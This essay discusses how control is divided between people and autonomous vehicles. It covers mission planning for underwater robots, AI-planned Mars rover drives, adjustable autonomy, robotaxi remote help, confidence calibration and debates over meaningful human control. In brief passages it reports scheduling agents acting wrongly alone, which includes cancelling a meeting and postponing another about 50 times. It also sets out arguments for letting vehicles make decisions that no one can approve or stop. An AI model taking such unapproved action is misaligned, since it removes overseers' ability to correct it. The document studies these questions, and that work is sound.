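The method took its present form in Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018), *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*. Planners write a mission as a series of goals and attach constraints to them, such as a minimum distance from shipping. A goal can end in success, failure or an exception, meaning the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. Planners specify the next goal for each of these outcomes, so the vehicle never has to decide for itself what to do after a setback.

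The researchers' standard example is an AUV that searches two areas, takes a sample and meets another vehicle.

| Goal | Next step after success | Next step after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample from Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort |

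Throughout the mission, the vehicle must know its position accurately enough, have working safety equipment, and be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 m. Other constraints apply only to certain goals. During Goals 1 to 4, the vehicle must stay either 1,000 m to the side of any shipping lane or at least 20 m deep. Goal 5 has no such limit, presumably because the way home may cross a lane and end at the surface. All the mission equipment must work during Goals 1 to 3, but the vehicle can still return home with a broken sampler.

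Suppose the AUV searches Area A successfully but cannot get a sample because it finds rock where the planners expected mud. Goal 2 has failed, so the vehicle goes straight to the recovery position. If the sampler breaks, the vehicle can no longer satisfy a constraint, so Goal 2 ends in an exception. The planners can choose a different next step for an exception than for a failure. For instance, an exception during the search of Area A sends the vehicle directly to the meeting in Area C.

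A commander reading this plan might well object to one of its branches. Rock in Area A cancels the meeting, so the second vehicle may wait in Area C for a partner that has already returned. The planners may have intended this or overlooked it, but either way the commander can see it in a five-row table and change it before launch.

### Checking the mission before launch

Planners check a mission in three stages, and repeat them until it passes. First, they write the orders in a form that both people and the vehicle's software can read. Second, they use a program to look for contradictions, such as a goal the vehicle can never reach or a loop that would keep the mission from ending. This program also compares the orders with a description of the vehicle, and rejects the mission if the vehicle lacks the equipment to carry out a goal or to detect that it is about to break a constraint. An AUV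 that can detect ships only out to 3,000 m should fail the check for the mission above. Finally, the planners run the mission in a simulator.

A tester can also rehearse the plan at a keyboard. The program gives the first goal, the tester types in how it ended, and the program gives the next one. If goals could only succeed or fail, the example mission could unfold in 18 ways. Allowing exceptions as a third ending adds more, but five goals with no loops can produce at most 3⁵ = 243, few enough for a patient tester to try them all.

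Brutzman and colleagues also expect the commander to understand the orders and believe that their own crew could carry them out. This test is useful because it limits how complicated a mission can become. A plan with 200 goals might pass every automatic check, but no commander could honestly claim to have read it properly.

These checks can show that a plan is coherent, but not that the vehicle will perceive its surroundings correctly. The software that carries out a goal, for example by choosing where to search next, is too complicated to test on every possible seabed. The NPS researchers therefore set a time limit. A search that runs too long counts as a failure, and the mission continues along a planned branch. This handles a vehicle that gets stuck, but not one that wrongly reports success, or that misses a ship 800 m away and so never registers an exception. Such a vehicle would follow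 the approved plan to a bad result.

The description of the vehicle may also be wrong, since planners supply it. Brutzman and colleagues want the Navy to require vehicles to qualify for each kind of mission, much as sailors must. As of 2020, they had run their missions only in simulation, and neither Phoenix nor Aries had carried ethical constraints, so the complete method had not been tested at sea.

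### A day's driving on Mars

Rover teams have settled decisions in advance for decades because they have had no alternative. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the lab's routine for driving NASA's Mars rovers. Specialists called drivers study the terrain using images and status data from Mars, then sketch a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. The team simulates the drive and sends the commands through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. The rover carries them out, steering round obstacles between waypoints by itself, and the drivers see the result later.

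On 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 246 m in two and a half hours, while signals between Mars and Earth took about 20 minutes each way. The rover does not set off until its drivers send the day's plan, so they are in the loop for the plan, and they are in command once the drive begins.

That drive and one of 210 m two days earlier were the first on another world to be planned by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it then built the route from ten-metre segments, revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

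The engineers ran those commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation tested whether the rover's software could use the commands, predicted the rover's position along the route, and checked for hazards. The engineers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic, made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, photographs from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the images from orbit. Claude did not have the ground photographs, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

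Perseverance's drivers evidently influenced the route it followed. JPL's announcement describes Claude's route as made "without the input of human route planners", which may be true of the draft.

People who want to settle decisions in advance can accept a machine-drafted plan, provided that reviewers have the time and information to correct it. In December they had both, but the correction depended on photographs that the planner lacked, and a simulation can only predict hazards that are in its model of the ground. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve their route-planning time. If they use the saved time for more drives, as Anthropic expects, they should keep the review at its full length. Two drives, described by the organisations that carried them out, are too few to show how often a review would catch a serious mistake.

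People make such mistakes too. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

Mars also suits this way of working unusually well. A rover can stop when something looks wrong, nobody else uses the ground it drives on, and its planners can correct a mistaken assumption the next day. An AUV that spends three days under the ice may get only one plan, so its planners have to anticipate three days of surprises, and they can't assume that stopping will always be safe.

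### Duties that are hard to write down

The main objection is that nobody can write down everything a vehicle ought to do. The law requires good seamanship, which came up in the MUM interviews. Rule 2 of the international collision regulations makes crews answerable for neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen, and lets them depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Hey, if you're here, who's steering the ship?* asks whether artificial intelligence could exercise this ordinary practice. Planners who settle everything beforehand have an even harder job than the software would, because they must describe special circumstances before any arise.

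The duty to rescue people at sea is a more specific example. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make ships' masters help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost, as far as they can without serious danger to their ship or the people aboard. A master who learns of people in distress must go to them as fast as possible, if that is reasonable. Halog (2026) points out in *(No) Help in Sight* that the duty is part of customary law as well as treaties.

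A human master can usually apply these words easily. To put them into a mission plan, someone has to specify how a vehicle recognises a person, how it tells danger from recreation, and how much risk to itself is reasonable. A head in the water may belong to a swimmer, a diver waiting for a boat, or somebody about to drown.

Two of the NPS example missions involve rescue and avoid most of this difficulty. In Sailor Overboard, an uncrewed aircraft or boat finds a sailor who has fallen from a ship and stays nearby until the sailor is safe. In Lifeboat Tracking, a vehicle beyond the horizon finds a drifting lifeboat, follows it and acts as a beacon. It has prepared instructions for low fuel and lost contact. In both missions, a person has already recognised the emergency and made rescue the vehicle's task, which no one has done for a vehicle that comes across a lifeboat while on a different errand.

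The search mission above illustrates the danger because one of its constraints keeps the AUV at least 1,000 m from any surface contact it detects, including a lifeboat. While that constraint applied, the AUV would follow the plan its commander had approved and stay away from the survivors.

Planners who thought of this could add another constraint, that the vehicle has detected no distress signal. If it detected one, the current goal would end in an exception, and the next goal would be to surface, report the position and wait nearby. If the AUV was near the surface, this would work for a lifeboat with a radio beacon, because beacons transmit standard signals that software can recognise. It would not help a person clinging to wreckage without a beacon, and no mission plan will let a small AUV lift someone out of the water.

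If the duty is to help the people a vehicle finds, an operator could also evade it by building a vehicle that never finds anyone. Regulators have moved to prevent this for large ships. Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decided that unmanned ships should be capable of assisting people in distress.

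The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages and is voluntary for at least its first two years, according to CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026). It therefore excludes research AUVs, but it shows how far regulators are willing to rely on decisions made before departure. They evidently also want human oversight during the voyage. Each ship keeps a master with overall responsibility, even if not on board, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports. The crew, wherever they are, should also be able to supervise the ship and override it if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*. A cargo ship can usually carry a satellite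 aerial above the waterline, but an AUV under ice cannot, so a similar requirement for AUVs would rule out much of their work there.

Tsimplis, in *Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships*, argues that the master's duty to assist is one way states meet their own responsibility. If he is right, a state might meet some of it by other means, such as putting more rescue boats along the routes unmanned ships use. This would spare planners an impossible drafting job, but a rescue boat may be hours away when an unmanned ship is close by.

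### Narrowing the mission

Planners can also answer the objection by choosing areas and tasks in which unwritten duties rarely arise. An AUV beneath thick winter ice is very unlikely to meet a lifeboat. Closer to shore, its operators can close the area to other traffic, warn local boats and keep the vehicle deep. They can also limit what it does. A vehicle that only takes measurements needs fewer instructions than one that moves equipment on the seabed and may have to tell an abandoned cable from a live one.

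This reply is reasonable, but a case that is rare on one mission may be common across a fleet. Suppose an AUV meets a situation its planners should have provided for but didn't once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of meeting at least one such situation in T hours is 1 − e^(−T/1000). For a single 24-hour mission that is 2.4%, which an operator might accept. For a hundred such missions it is 91%. If narrowing the area and task makes these situations ten times rarer, the chance over a hundred missions falls to 21%. That would be fine if the worst outcome were a lost sample, but hard to defend if it were a person drowning.

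Restricting where a vehicle may go is a mild form of withholding control from it, and people lose whatever it could have done in the places it avoids. A vehicle with a cautious plan also abandons its goals more often, because each constraint is another reason to stop early. A survey vehicle that heads home whenever it detects an unexpected ship will be safe in a busy strait, but it may return with very little survey data.

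An area with few surprises of one kind can have many of another. A vehicle under an ice shelf will almost never meet a person who needs rescue, but much of the water there has no reliable chart, so the planners know little about the obstacles it will meet. A harbour approach has excellent charts but plenty of boats, swimmers and divers. A closed test range has good charts and empty water, but its operators have usually surveyed it many times already.

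## The case for letting the vehicle ask for help

Planners cannot foresee every surprise in a busy harbour, but they can instruct the vehicle to contact a person when it meets something the plan doesn't cover. Some engineers would base the whole division of control on this idea. They think the vehicle should pass a decision to a person when a mistake would be serious, the vehicle is uncertain, and the link is good enough for an answer to be worth waiting for, and that it should make all other decisions itself.

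### Adjustable autonomy

"Adjustable autonomy" means that authority over a decision can pass between person and vehicle during the mission. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, a 1998 NASA paper by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, described how this might work at a crewed base. Many systems at the time offered only manual or autonomous operation. The NASA engineers wanted many levels of autonomy, which the user, another system or the vehicle itself could change while the vehicle was working.

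A level of autonomy could mean several things. A rover needs more autonomy to find signs of layering in a rock than to drive straight for 10 m. It also has more autonomy if it controls its instruments as well as its wheels, if it can override a harmful command, or if it works alone for a year instead of a day.

One argument for letting a rover call for help is that it makes the rover simpler to build. A rover that must handle everything alone needs software for many situations it will probably never meet, and that software takes up development time and computing power. An astronaut can also take over the steering, but the rover's software should still prevent them from accidentally overturning the rover or draining the battery that powers its radio.

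The state of the link matters because a person's attention helps only if it reaches the vehicle. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, treat inattention as a kind of delay, since a robot has to wait when its operator turns to another robot, just as it does when its operator is far away. They sketch how a robot's effectiveness changes the longer it goes without attention. A hand-steered robot starts as the most effective but soon fails. A fully autonomous robot starts lower but stays level, and one that follows waypoints declines more slowly than the hand-steered robot. A robot that can switch between these modes can therefore use close human control while contact is good and rely on itself as contact becomes rarer.

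The European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried selectable levels of autonomy in their Surface Avatar experiments. Astronauts on the International Space Station commanded robots in a German laboratory that stood in for the surface of another world. They could steer a robot directly or give it a whole task to carry out. A crew orbiting Mars could work this way with far less delay than a team on Earth. However, the astronauts chose the level of autonomy themselves, whereas a vehicle that asks for help has to start the transfer of control.

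### What to do when nobody answers

A vehicle that asks for help also needs a plan for what to do if no one answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in software agents, each called Friday, that managed a research group's meetings in 2000. An early version of Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask its user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

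The researchers then had Friday act alone after five minutes without a reply. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when no reply came in time. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A vehicle could fail in similar ways. An AUV that keeps waiting for a reply under the ice runs down its battery, and one that acts after a fixed time may take the risk it had asked about.

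Scerri and his colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a sequence of steps, prepared in advance, that sets who has control and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to answer and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that changes arrangements with others to gain time. Friday could tell everyone that the meeting would start 15 minutes late. An AUV could tell a second vehicle to wait longer at their meeting point.

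Giving a person more time to reply has a downside, and the researchers found that it is most worthwhile when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. The extra time doesn't help if the person is about to answer anyway or will never answer.

The revised Fridays chose strategies by estimating how soon the user would reply, how much better the user's decision would be, and how much the delay would inconvenience everyone else. Users took an average of five minutes to reply when they were at a workstation and an hour when Friday had to reach them on a handheld device. A limit on rescheduling prevented a repeat of the 50 postponements. Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users they made at least half of the postponements without help. The researchers considered these decisions consistently sensible, though a bad one was unlikely to do worse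 than annoy a colleague.

### When asking pays

The same reasoning can show when a vehicle should ask. Suppose it asks, waits for at most a time T, and then decides for itself. Compared with deciding immediately, its expected gain is:

gain = V × (chance of a reply by time T) − expected cost of waiting

V is how much better a person's answer is than the vehicle's own choice. It depends on the stakes and the vehicle's uncertainty. If a wrong decision loses 20 units of value, and asking a person cuts its probability from 30% to 10%, then V is 20 × 0.2 = 4 units.

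The numbers in this example are invented. Let V be 4, and let a signal take d minutes to travel to the person and back. No reply can arrive before then. Afterwards, replies arrive at a rate of 0.5 a minute, so the person takes two minutes to answer on average. The loss from waiting grows faster the longer the vehicle waits, perhaps because a current is carrying it towards a hazard. After t minutes, the loss is growing by 0.2t units a minute and totals 0.1t² units.

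The vehicle should stop waiting when further waiting costs more than it is likely to bring. Once a reply is possible, waiting brings an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2 units a minute. The cost reaches the same rate when 0.2t = 2, which is at 10 minutes. Setting T to 10 gives:

gain = 4(1 − e^(−0.5(10 − d))) − 0.1d² − ∫ 0.2t e^(−0.5(t − d)) dt, with the integral running from t = d to t = 10

The term 0.1d² is the penalty for waiting while no reply can arrive. The integral is the penalty for waiting after that, weighted by the chance that the vehicle is still waiting.

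| Signal round trip | Chance of a reply by 10 minutes | Value of the likely replies | Expected cost of waiting | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98% | 3.9 | 1.9 | +2.0 |
| 4 minutes | 95% | 3.8 | 3.8 | About 0 |
| 6 minutes | 86% | 3.5 | 6.2 | −2.7 |

With a round trip of 6 minutes, the vehicle should decide for itself, because a reply would not be worth the wait even though it would very probably arrive within the intervention window. But if the vehicle has mistakenly asked and has already waited 6 minutes, it should keep waiting until the tenth minute, since those 6 minutes are lost either way and a reply may now arrive at any moment.

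Slowing down can change the result. Suppose the vehicle with the 6-minute round trip can halve the loss from waiting by slowing down. Waiting up to 20 minutes is then justified, and asking gains about 0.6 units instead of losing 2.7. The vehicle should slow down and ask, provided that slowing down loses less than 0.6 units in other ways.

Scerri and colleagues also show that a vehicle that was right to ask for help should wait indefinitely if each extra minute of waiting does no more harm than the last and a reply remains equally likely. A rover parked on firm ground nearly meets these conditions, at least until it needs to move for power or warmth.

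A vehicle with an unreliable link often cannot distinguish a busy operator from a broken connection. Each minute without a reply makes it more likely that the connection is broken. If there was a one-in-five chance from the start that no reply could arrive, a vehicle with a 2-minute round-trip delay that would otherwise wait 10 minutes should give up after about 5. Designers who set the waiting time from tests on a working link will therefore make it too long.

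A vehicle can sometimes reduce its uncertainty without asking for help. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes software that plans a relief convoy's route after an earthquake. It divides the map into squares and estimates the chance of crossing each one safely, as well as how reliable that estimate is. The operator sets the acceptable risk for each part of the mission, and the software can ask for help when a part might exceed it. It can also send scout vehicles to inspect the most uncertain squares. An AUV out of contact could do something similar by making another sonar pass over an object, which also takes time but doesn't need a communication link.

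### Robotaxi remote assistance

Robotaxi companies already use such a system, called remote assistance, on public roads. A distant person answers a vehicle's question or suggests a course while the vehicle keeps driving itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the company's cars start the exchange with a specific request, and the car's software can use or reject the agent's advice. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* gives examples of what an agent may have to decide, such as whether the car should abandon a blocked lane or how it should treat an unexpected construction zone.

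Letting the car reject advice is sensible because the scene may have changed since the agent saw it. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 m during the round trip to a US agent and 7 m during the round trip to an agent abroad, though the difference hardly matters if the car has stopped to ask for help.

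Waymo's agents can do a little more than advise. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that a specialist team in the United States has a tool that could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph in rare circumstances. A US Senate investigation found that only Tesla authorises its remote staff to drive robotaxis directly, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026). Yet Tesla told California's regulator that its vehicles remain responsible for the driving task, Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Both accounts can be true only if Tesla was describing its ordinary remote assistance and not the occasions when staff drive.

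Particle News also reports Waymo's claim that its cars resolve most of their requests before a human agent responds. So the cars ask early and keep working on the problem while they wait. Scerri and colleagues deliberately left out strategies that try two decision-makers at once. Including them makes asking more attractive, because a car that finds its own answer can proceed without waiting for the agent. This wastes some of the agents' attention, but the shorter delays may justify it.

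Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. These figures date from March, and the ratio may have changed since. By September, Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and still did not publish its exact fleet size, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

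Markey (2026), the senator who led the investigation, told the US road safety regulator that the companies had refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The staffing figures set a rough upper limit. If every request took an agent one minute and the agents never paused, the average car could get an answer at most once every 43 minutes. The real rate is presumably much lower, since agents need spare time for when many cars ask at once. This happened during a San Francisco power cut, which left Waymo with a backlog of requests, according to Stanford CIS.

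A low rate of requests for help would not prove that the cars drive well, because an overconfident car also asks rarely. Regulators would also need to know how often cars went wrong without asking, and how often the people they asked gave wrong answers. TechDefused's *Robotaxi companies won't reveal remote operator intervention rates* reports, for example, that a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after incorrect remote input.

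### An AUV that asks a diver

A robotaxi can send its agent a view of the street, but an AUV has to send its question in far fewer bits. *Human-machine teaming dives underwater*, published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory in March 2026, describes a project that pairs an AUV with a diver. The AUV is faster, has more endurance and can do the navigation calculations, while the diver is better at recognising objects and working by hand.

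The laboratory is developing a classifier, a program that labels the objects in camera and sonar images. Sonar works in dark or cloudy water, but its images show only shapes and shadows. When the classifier has low confidence in a label, it is meant to send the diver a short message with the most likely label ("tyre", say) and the outline of a box around the object. The diver can confirm the label or direct the classifier to a different part of the image.

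Images take too long to send by sound, so the team is looking for the smallest message that would still be useful. A box needs only four numbers, and the label and confidence need two more. At 10 bits each, the message is 60 bits, which takes less than a second to send even at 100 bits a second. The diver may also be close enough to look at the object directly, whereas an operator on shore could hardly judge from six numbers alone whether it was really a tyre.

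The team has tested parts of this system separately. Boats stood in for the diver in trials off New England and on the Charles River in Boston. In the summer of 2025, divers carried a tube-shaped device in tests at a research centre on the Great Lakes. The device measured their depth, their motion and their distance from the AUV, but the divers could not send answers to the AUV. These tests can therefore help show whether an AUV and a diver can keep track of each other, but not whether the diver's advice improves the AUV's decisions.

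### Sharing a task on the seabed

A person and a machine can also share a task throughout, not only when the machine becomes uncertain. In *Enabling Robotic Manipulation in Remote Environments with Shared Autonomy*, Phung (2023) developed SHARC, a system that works this way to take samples from the deep sea. Normally a trained pilot on a ship controls an ROV's mechanical arm while watching several video feeds. SHARC lets scientists on shore direct the arm with speech and hand gestures, using a virtual reality headset.

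The software detects the tools, keeps a model of the vehicle up to date and builds a three-dimensional picture of the seabed. The scientists interpret the video and choose where to sample. This division of work suits a low-bandwidth link because the headset can keep showing the picture between updates, whereas someone controlling the arm manually from video needs frequent new images.

Phung compared the two methods using a mechanical arm in a laboratory. Participants picked up a block and pushed a sampling tube into a target. When the video ran at less than one frame every two seconds, novices using SHARC finished faster than expert pilots using the usual controller. Both novices and pilots also completed more tasks and placed the tube more precisely with SHARC. The comparison changed the display and the method of control together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

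In September 2021, scientists without piloting experience used SHARC to take an X-ray measurement of a microbial mat more than 1,000 m deep off California. They positioned the probe to within centimetres, and the measurement showed more iron in the mat than in its surroundings. The ship's crew worked with them, so this was not a test of an unattended vehicle. SHARC also needs a working link, even if it carries only an occasional image. Under ice, without a cable, an AUV would have to choose the sampling site itself or return without a sample.

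### Errors the vehicle does not suspect

A vehicle that decides when to ask for help must first detect that it needs help, and it can fail to do so when it assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. The Lincoln Laboratory team mentions a tyre so overgrown with mussels that it no longer looks like one. If the classifier labels the tyre a rock with 98% confidence, the vehicle won't ask the diver about it.

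The formula for when asking is worthwhile has the same weakness, because the vehicle has to estimate V. In the earlier example, the vehicle was wrong 30% of the time, the person was wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake meant a loss of 20 units. If the vehicle estimates its own chance of error at 2%, it will calculate that a person's answer is worth 20 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −1.6 units and decide alone. The true value of asking is 4 units, before subtracting the loss from waiting. A better link or more staff would not correct the vehicle's estimate.

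Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating the vehicle's uncertainty. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the labels assigned with 80% confidence are correct. Engineers test the classifier on objects they have already identified and adjust its confidence to match its accuracy. If it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 98%, they can lower the reported figure to 70%, and the vehicle will begin to ask about those objects. With calibrated confidence, an operator who sets the vehicle to ask whenever it is less than 95% confident knows roughly how many errors to expect among the decisions it makes alone.

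However, calibration cannot remove confident errors. If a well-calibrated AUV labels 10,000 objects at 99% confidence, about 100 of the labels will be wrong, and it will not ask about any of them. Calibration also does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every object is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the vehicle no way to choose which objects to ask about.

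Calibration also depends on the conditions in which engineers tested the classifier. A vehicle most needs help in unfamiliar conditions, where its old confidence figures are least reliable. The problem is worse for sonar because large collections of labelled sonar images have historically been scarce, as the MIT article notes. Adjusting a classifier's confidence also won't make the vehicle ask about an object its sensors missed.

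This objection seems to me to rule out using the vehicle's uncertainty as the only trigger for a question. Planners can add triggers that do not depend on it. Friday's users could forbid it to act alone in certain circumstances, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. Planners could require an AUV to ask before it cuts any cable, however certain it is that the cable is dead. Even if the AUV is wrong about the cable, it can still detect that it is about to use its cutter. If the link is down, the AUV would have to leave the cable alone, so the planners would be withholding control over that one action.

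A rule about cutting won't help with a mine that the AUV has misclassified as a rock and passed. Operators could also have the vehicle send them a random sample of its confident classifications, but checking one in 50 would find only about two of those 100 errors. Once the AUV is back on deck, they can check many more against its recordings, in time to correct the classifier before the next dive.

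## The case for trusting the vehicle to decide

If operators check an AUV's recordings after each dive and find them good, they have a reason to let it decide more on the next one. Some philosophers and engineers would eventually let a vehicle make important decisions that nobody could approve or stop. They argue that human control of a highly autonomous vehicle often fails to achieve what supporters of that control want, and that there are other ways to establish trust in a vehicle.

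### Slow control or empty control

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on human control. The article extends a 2024 conference paper in which Albrecht and colleagues ask whether a system that demonstrably meets its safety requirements needs a human operator. Braun also co-wrote the MUM interview study.

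The demand for meaningful human control began in the debate about autonomous weapons. It has no agreed definition, and its supporters often don't specify whether they want it for safety, for responsibility or for something else. Albrecht and colleagues, who concentrate on responsibility, say a person is genuinely responsible for a vehicle's decision only if they are significantly involved in making it and have the expertise to judge it. This rules out both a passer-by with a stop button, who lacks the expertise, and an expert on shore with no link to the vehicle, who isn't involved in the decision.

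Having a person in the loop best meets the demand for meaningful human control, though having a person on the loop may be enough when less is at stake. Having a person only in command does not meet it, however carefully people prepared the dive. Underwater links rarely allow closer involvement than that, so on this view nobody has meaningful control over what an AUV does under ice.

If a highly autonomous vehicle has to wait for an operator's considered answer each time, it loses much of the speed that made autonomy attractive. If the operator has to keep up with the vehicle, they end up approving its decisions without assessing them. Even an expert with enough time may defer to the vehicle against their own judgement.

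The time a vehicle spends waiting depends on how often it needs approval. For the AUV 10 km away, each approval takes about 26 seconds, so one an hour would take up less than 1% of the mission, but one a minute would take up 43%. Albrecht and colleagues require human involvement only in ethically weighty decisions, and an AUV measuring water temperature makes very few of those. The dilemma is therefore serious for a vehicle that makes many ethically weighty decisions quickly, but mild for a slow survey with a working link.

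Where the ethical stakes are low and tests clearly show that a vehicle is safe, they find it hard to say what ethical objection would remain, and they would let other safeguards replace human control. But they consider high autonomy unjustified where somebody must be responsible for each decision, as they suggest may be true of weapons. In those cases, they would use software that supports a human decision, or a human-machine team in which the machine handles only the parts that are not ethically critical.

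That alternative offers little help under ice, because a person still needs a link to the vehicle to make the decision. Operators there would have to bar the vehicle from making critical decisions and leave undone any work that depends on them. It is also unclear which missions count as low-stakes, since even a seabed survey becomes high-stakes if the vehicle comes across a lifeboat.

### Reliability, competence and normative backing

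In the philosophical half of their paper, Schmitz and Braun propose trustworthiness as a standard for autonomous vehicles. They treat trust as a relation between a person, what that person trusts, and a task, so an operator can trust an AUV to map the seabed without trusting it to cut cables. They call this trust well founded only if the operator can track the three properties that they say justify it.

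Reliability is the disposition to carry out a task, and competence is the ability to do that particular task well. An AUV that returns from every dive with a complete survey is reliable even if the survey is poor. Schmitz and Braun give the example of language models that always produce an answer but sometimes make up the facts, so they are reliable but not very competent. When the MUM interviewees asked for a "reliable" vehicle, they often meant one that rarely makes mistakes, which is competence under these definitions.

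The third property, appropriate normative backing, means that the vehicle does the task in line with the aims of the person relying on it. A vehicle that collects its users' data for the manufacturer without permission would fail this condition however well it navigated. The definition mainly concerns the operator, though, and a fishing crew whose nets the vehicle might tear never chose to trust it. Schmitz and Braun add that the vehicle must obey the law, but this requirement protects the crew only as far as the law does.

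### Checking a vehicle that nobody watches

Albrecht and colleagues cite a principle from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines: other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive its testing and the stricter its governance should be. The principle is sensible but leaves open how much testing is enough.

If a vehicle completes *n* similar missions without failure, its operators can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty failure-free missions are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Showing that fewer than one mission in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 failure-free missions, and few AUVs will make that many dives. So operators also need evidence from simulators and from parts with a long history in other vehicles. They need to count every AUV that never came back, too, even though it leaves no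 recordings to explain why.

Operators can check the vehicle's competence with known objects on a test range and with recordings from real dives. Neither check shows what the sensors missed on a dive, so operators would also have to resurvey part of the area with a different instrument.

Normative backing is harder to judge from a recording, because a vehicle can favour its maker and still work well on nearly every dive. For example, a manufacturer that leases AUVs to scientists and bears the cost of any that disappear may set them to abandon a survey sooner than the scientists would. The scientists could check for this by simulating dives in which their interests conflict with the manufacturer's. Schmitz and Braun want developers to disclose how they observed ethical standards during development, but a customer can't easily verify such a disclosure, so an independent inspector would be useful.

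### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run parts of Deep Space 1, an experimental probe. Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals and let it work out the commands itself (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000).

One goal was to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit. Remote Agent's planner used a model of the spacecraft to work out that this required turning the camera towards certain asteroids and then photographing them. A second component, the executive, broke these tasks into commands. A third compared sensor readings with the model, diagnosed any faults and proposed repairs.

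The experiment began on a Monday, and by Tuesday morning Remote Agent had failed to switch off the probe's ion engine. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, a fault called a deadlock. The deadlock required very unlikely timing and had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing, according to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

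Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had found this kind of mistake in another part of the executive, but nobody caught the one in the code that later failed. In the earlier case, a monitoring process checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, so it missed any event that occurred between the check and the sleep. The researchers found the mistake with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software.

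The team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete and, overnight, designed a six-hour test to cover the rest. They also wrote a fix, but the project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. On Friday they ran the new test with the fault still in the software. The deadlock did not recur, but a lost message about the engine left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error was harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

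People had set the goals, chosen which of the probe's systems Remote Agent could use, and built in a single command that either the ground team or the probe's own fault protection could send to disable it. If a problem was too serious, the software would stop trying to solve it and wait for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. On Tuesday, Remote Agent seemed to be working normally apart from the blocked plan, and people worked out what had gone wrong. An AUV with the same fault under ice would need a separate onboard monitor to detect it and take over.

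### AEGIS

AEGIS, a program on NASA's Curiosity rover, makes a much smaller decision, which is where to aim the ChemCam laser that analyses what rocks are made of. When the rover arrives somewhere new, scientists can't choose a rock to study until they receive pictures, and hours of usable daylight may pass first. Curiosity used to fill some of this time by firing the laser at a preset angle. A team member says in JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* that it hit soil half the time.

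Since May 2016, AEGIS has aimed the instrument during this waiting time. It takes a picture, traces the outlines of rocks and discards unsuitable targets, including any that would risk pointing the instrument at the Sun. It then ranks the rest by features such as size, shape and brightness, and aims at the best. A full run takes up to seven and a half minutes.

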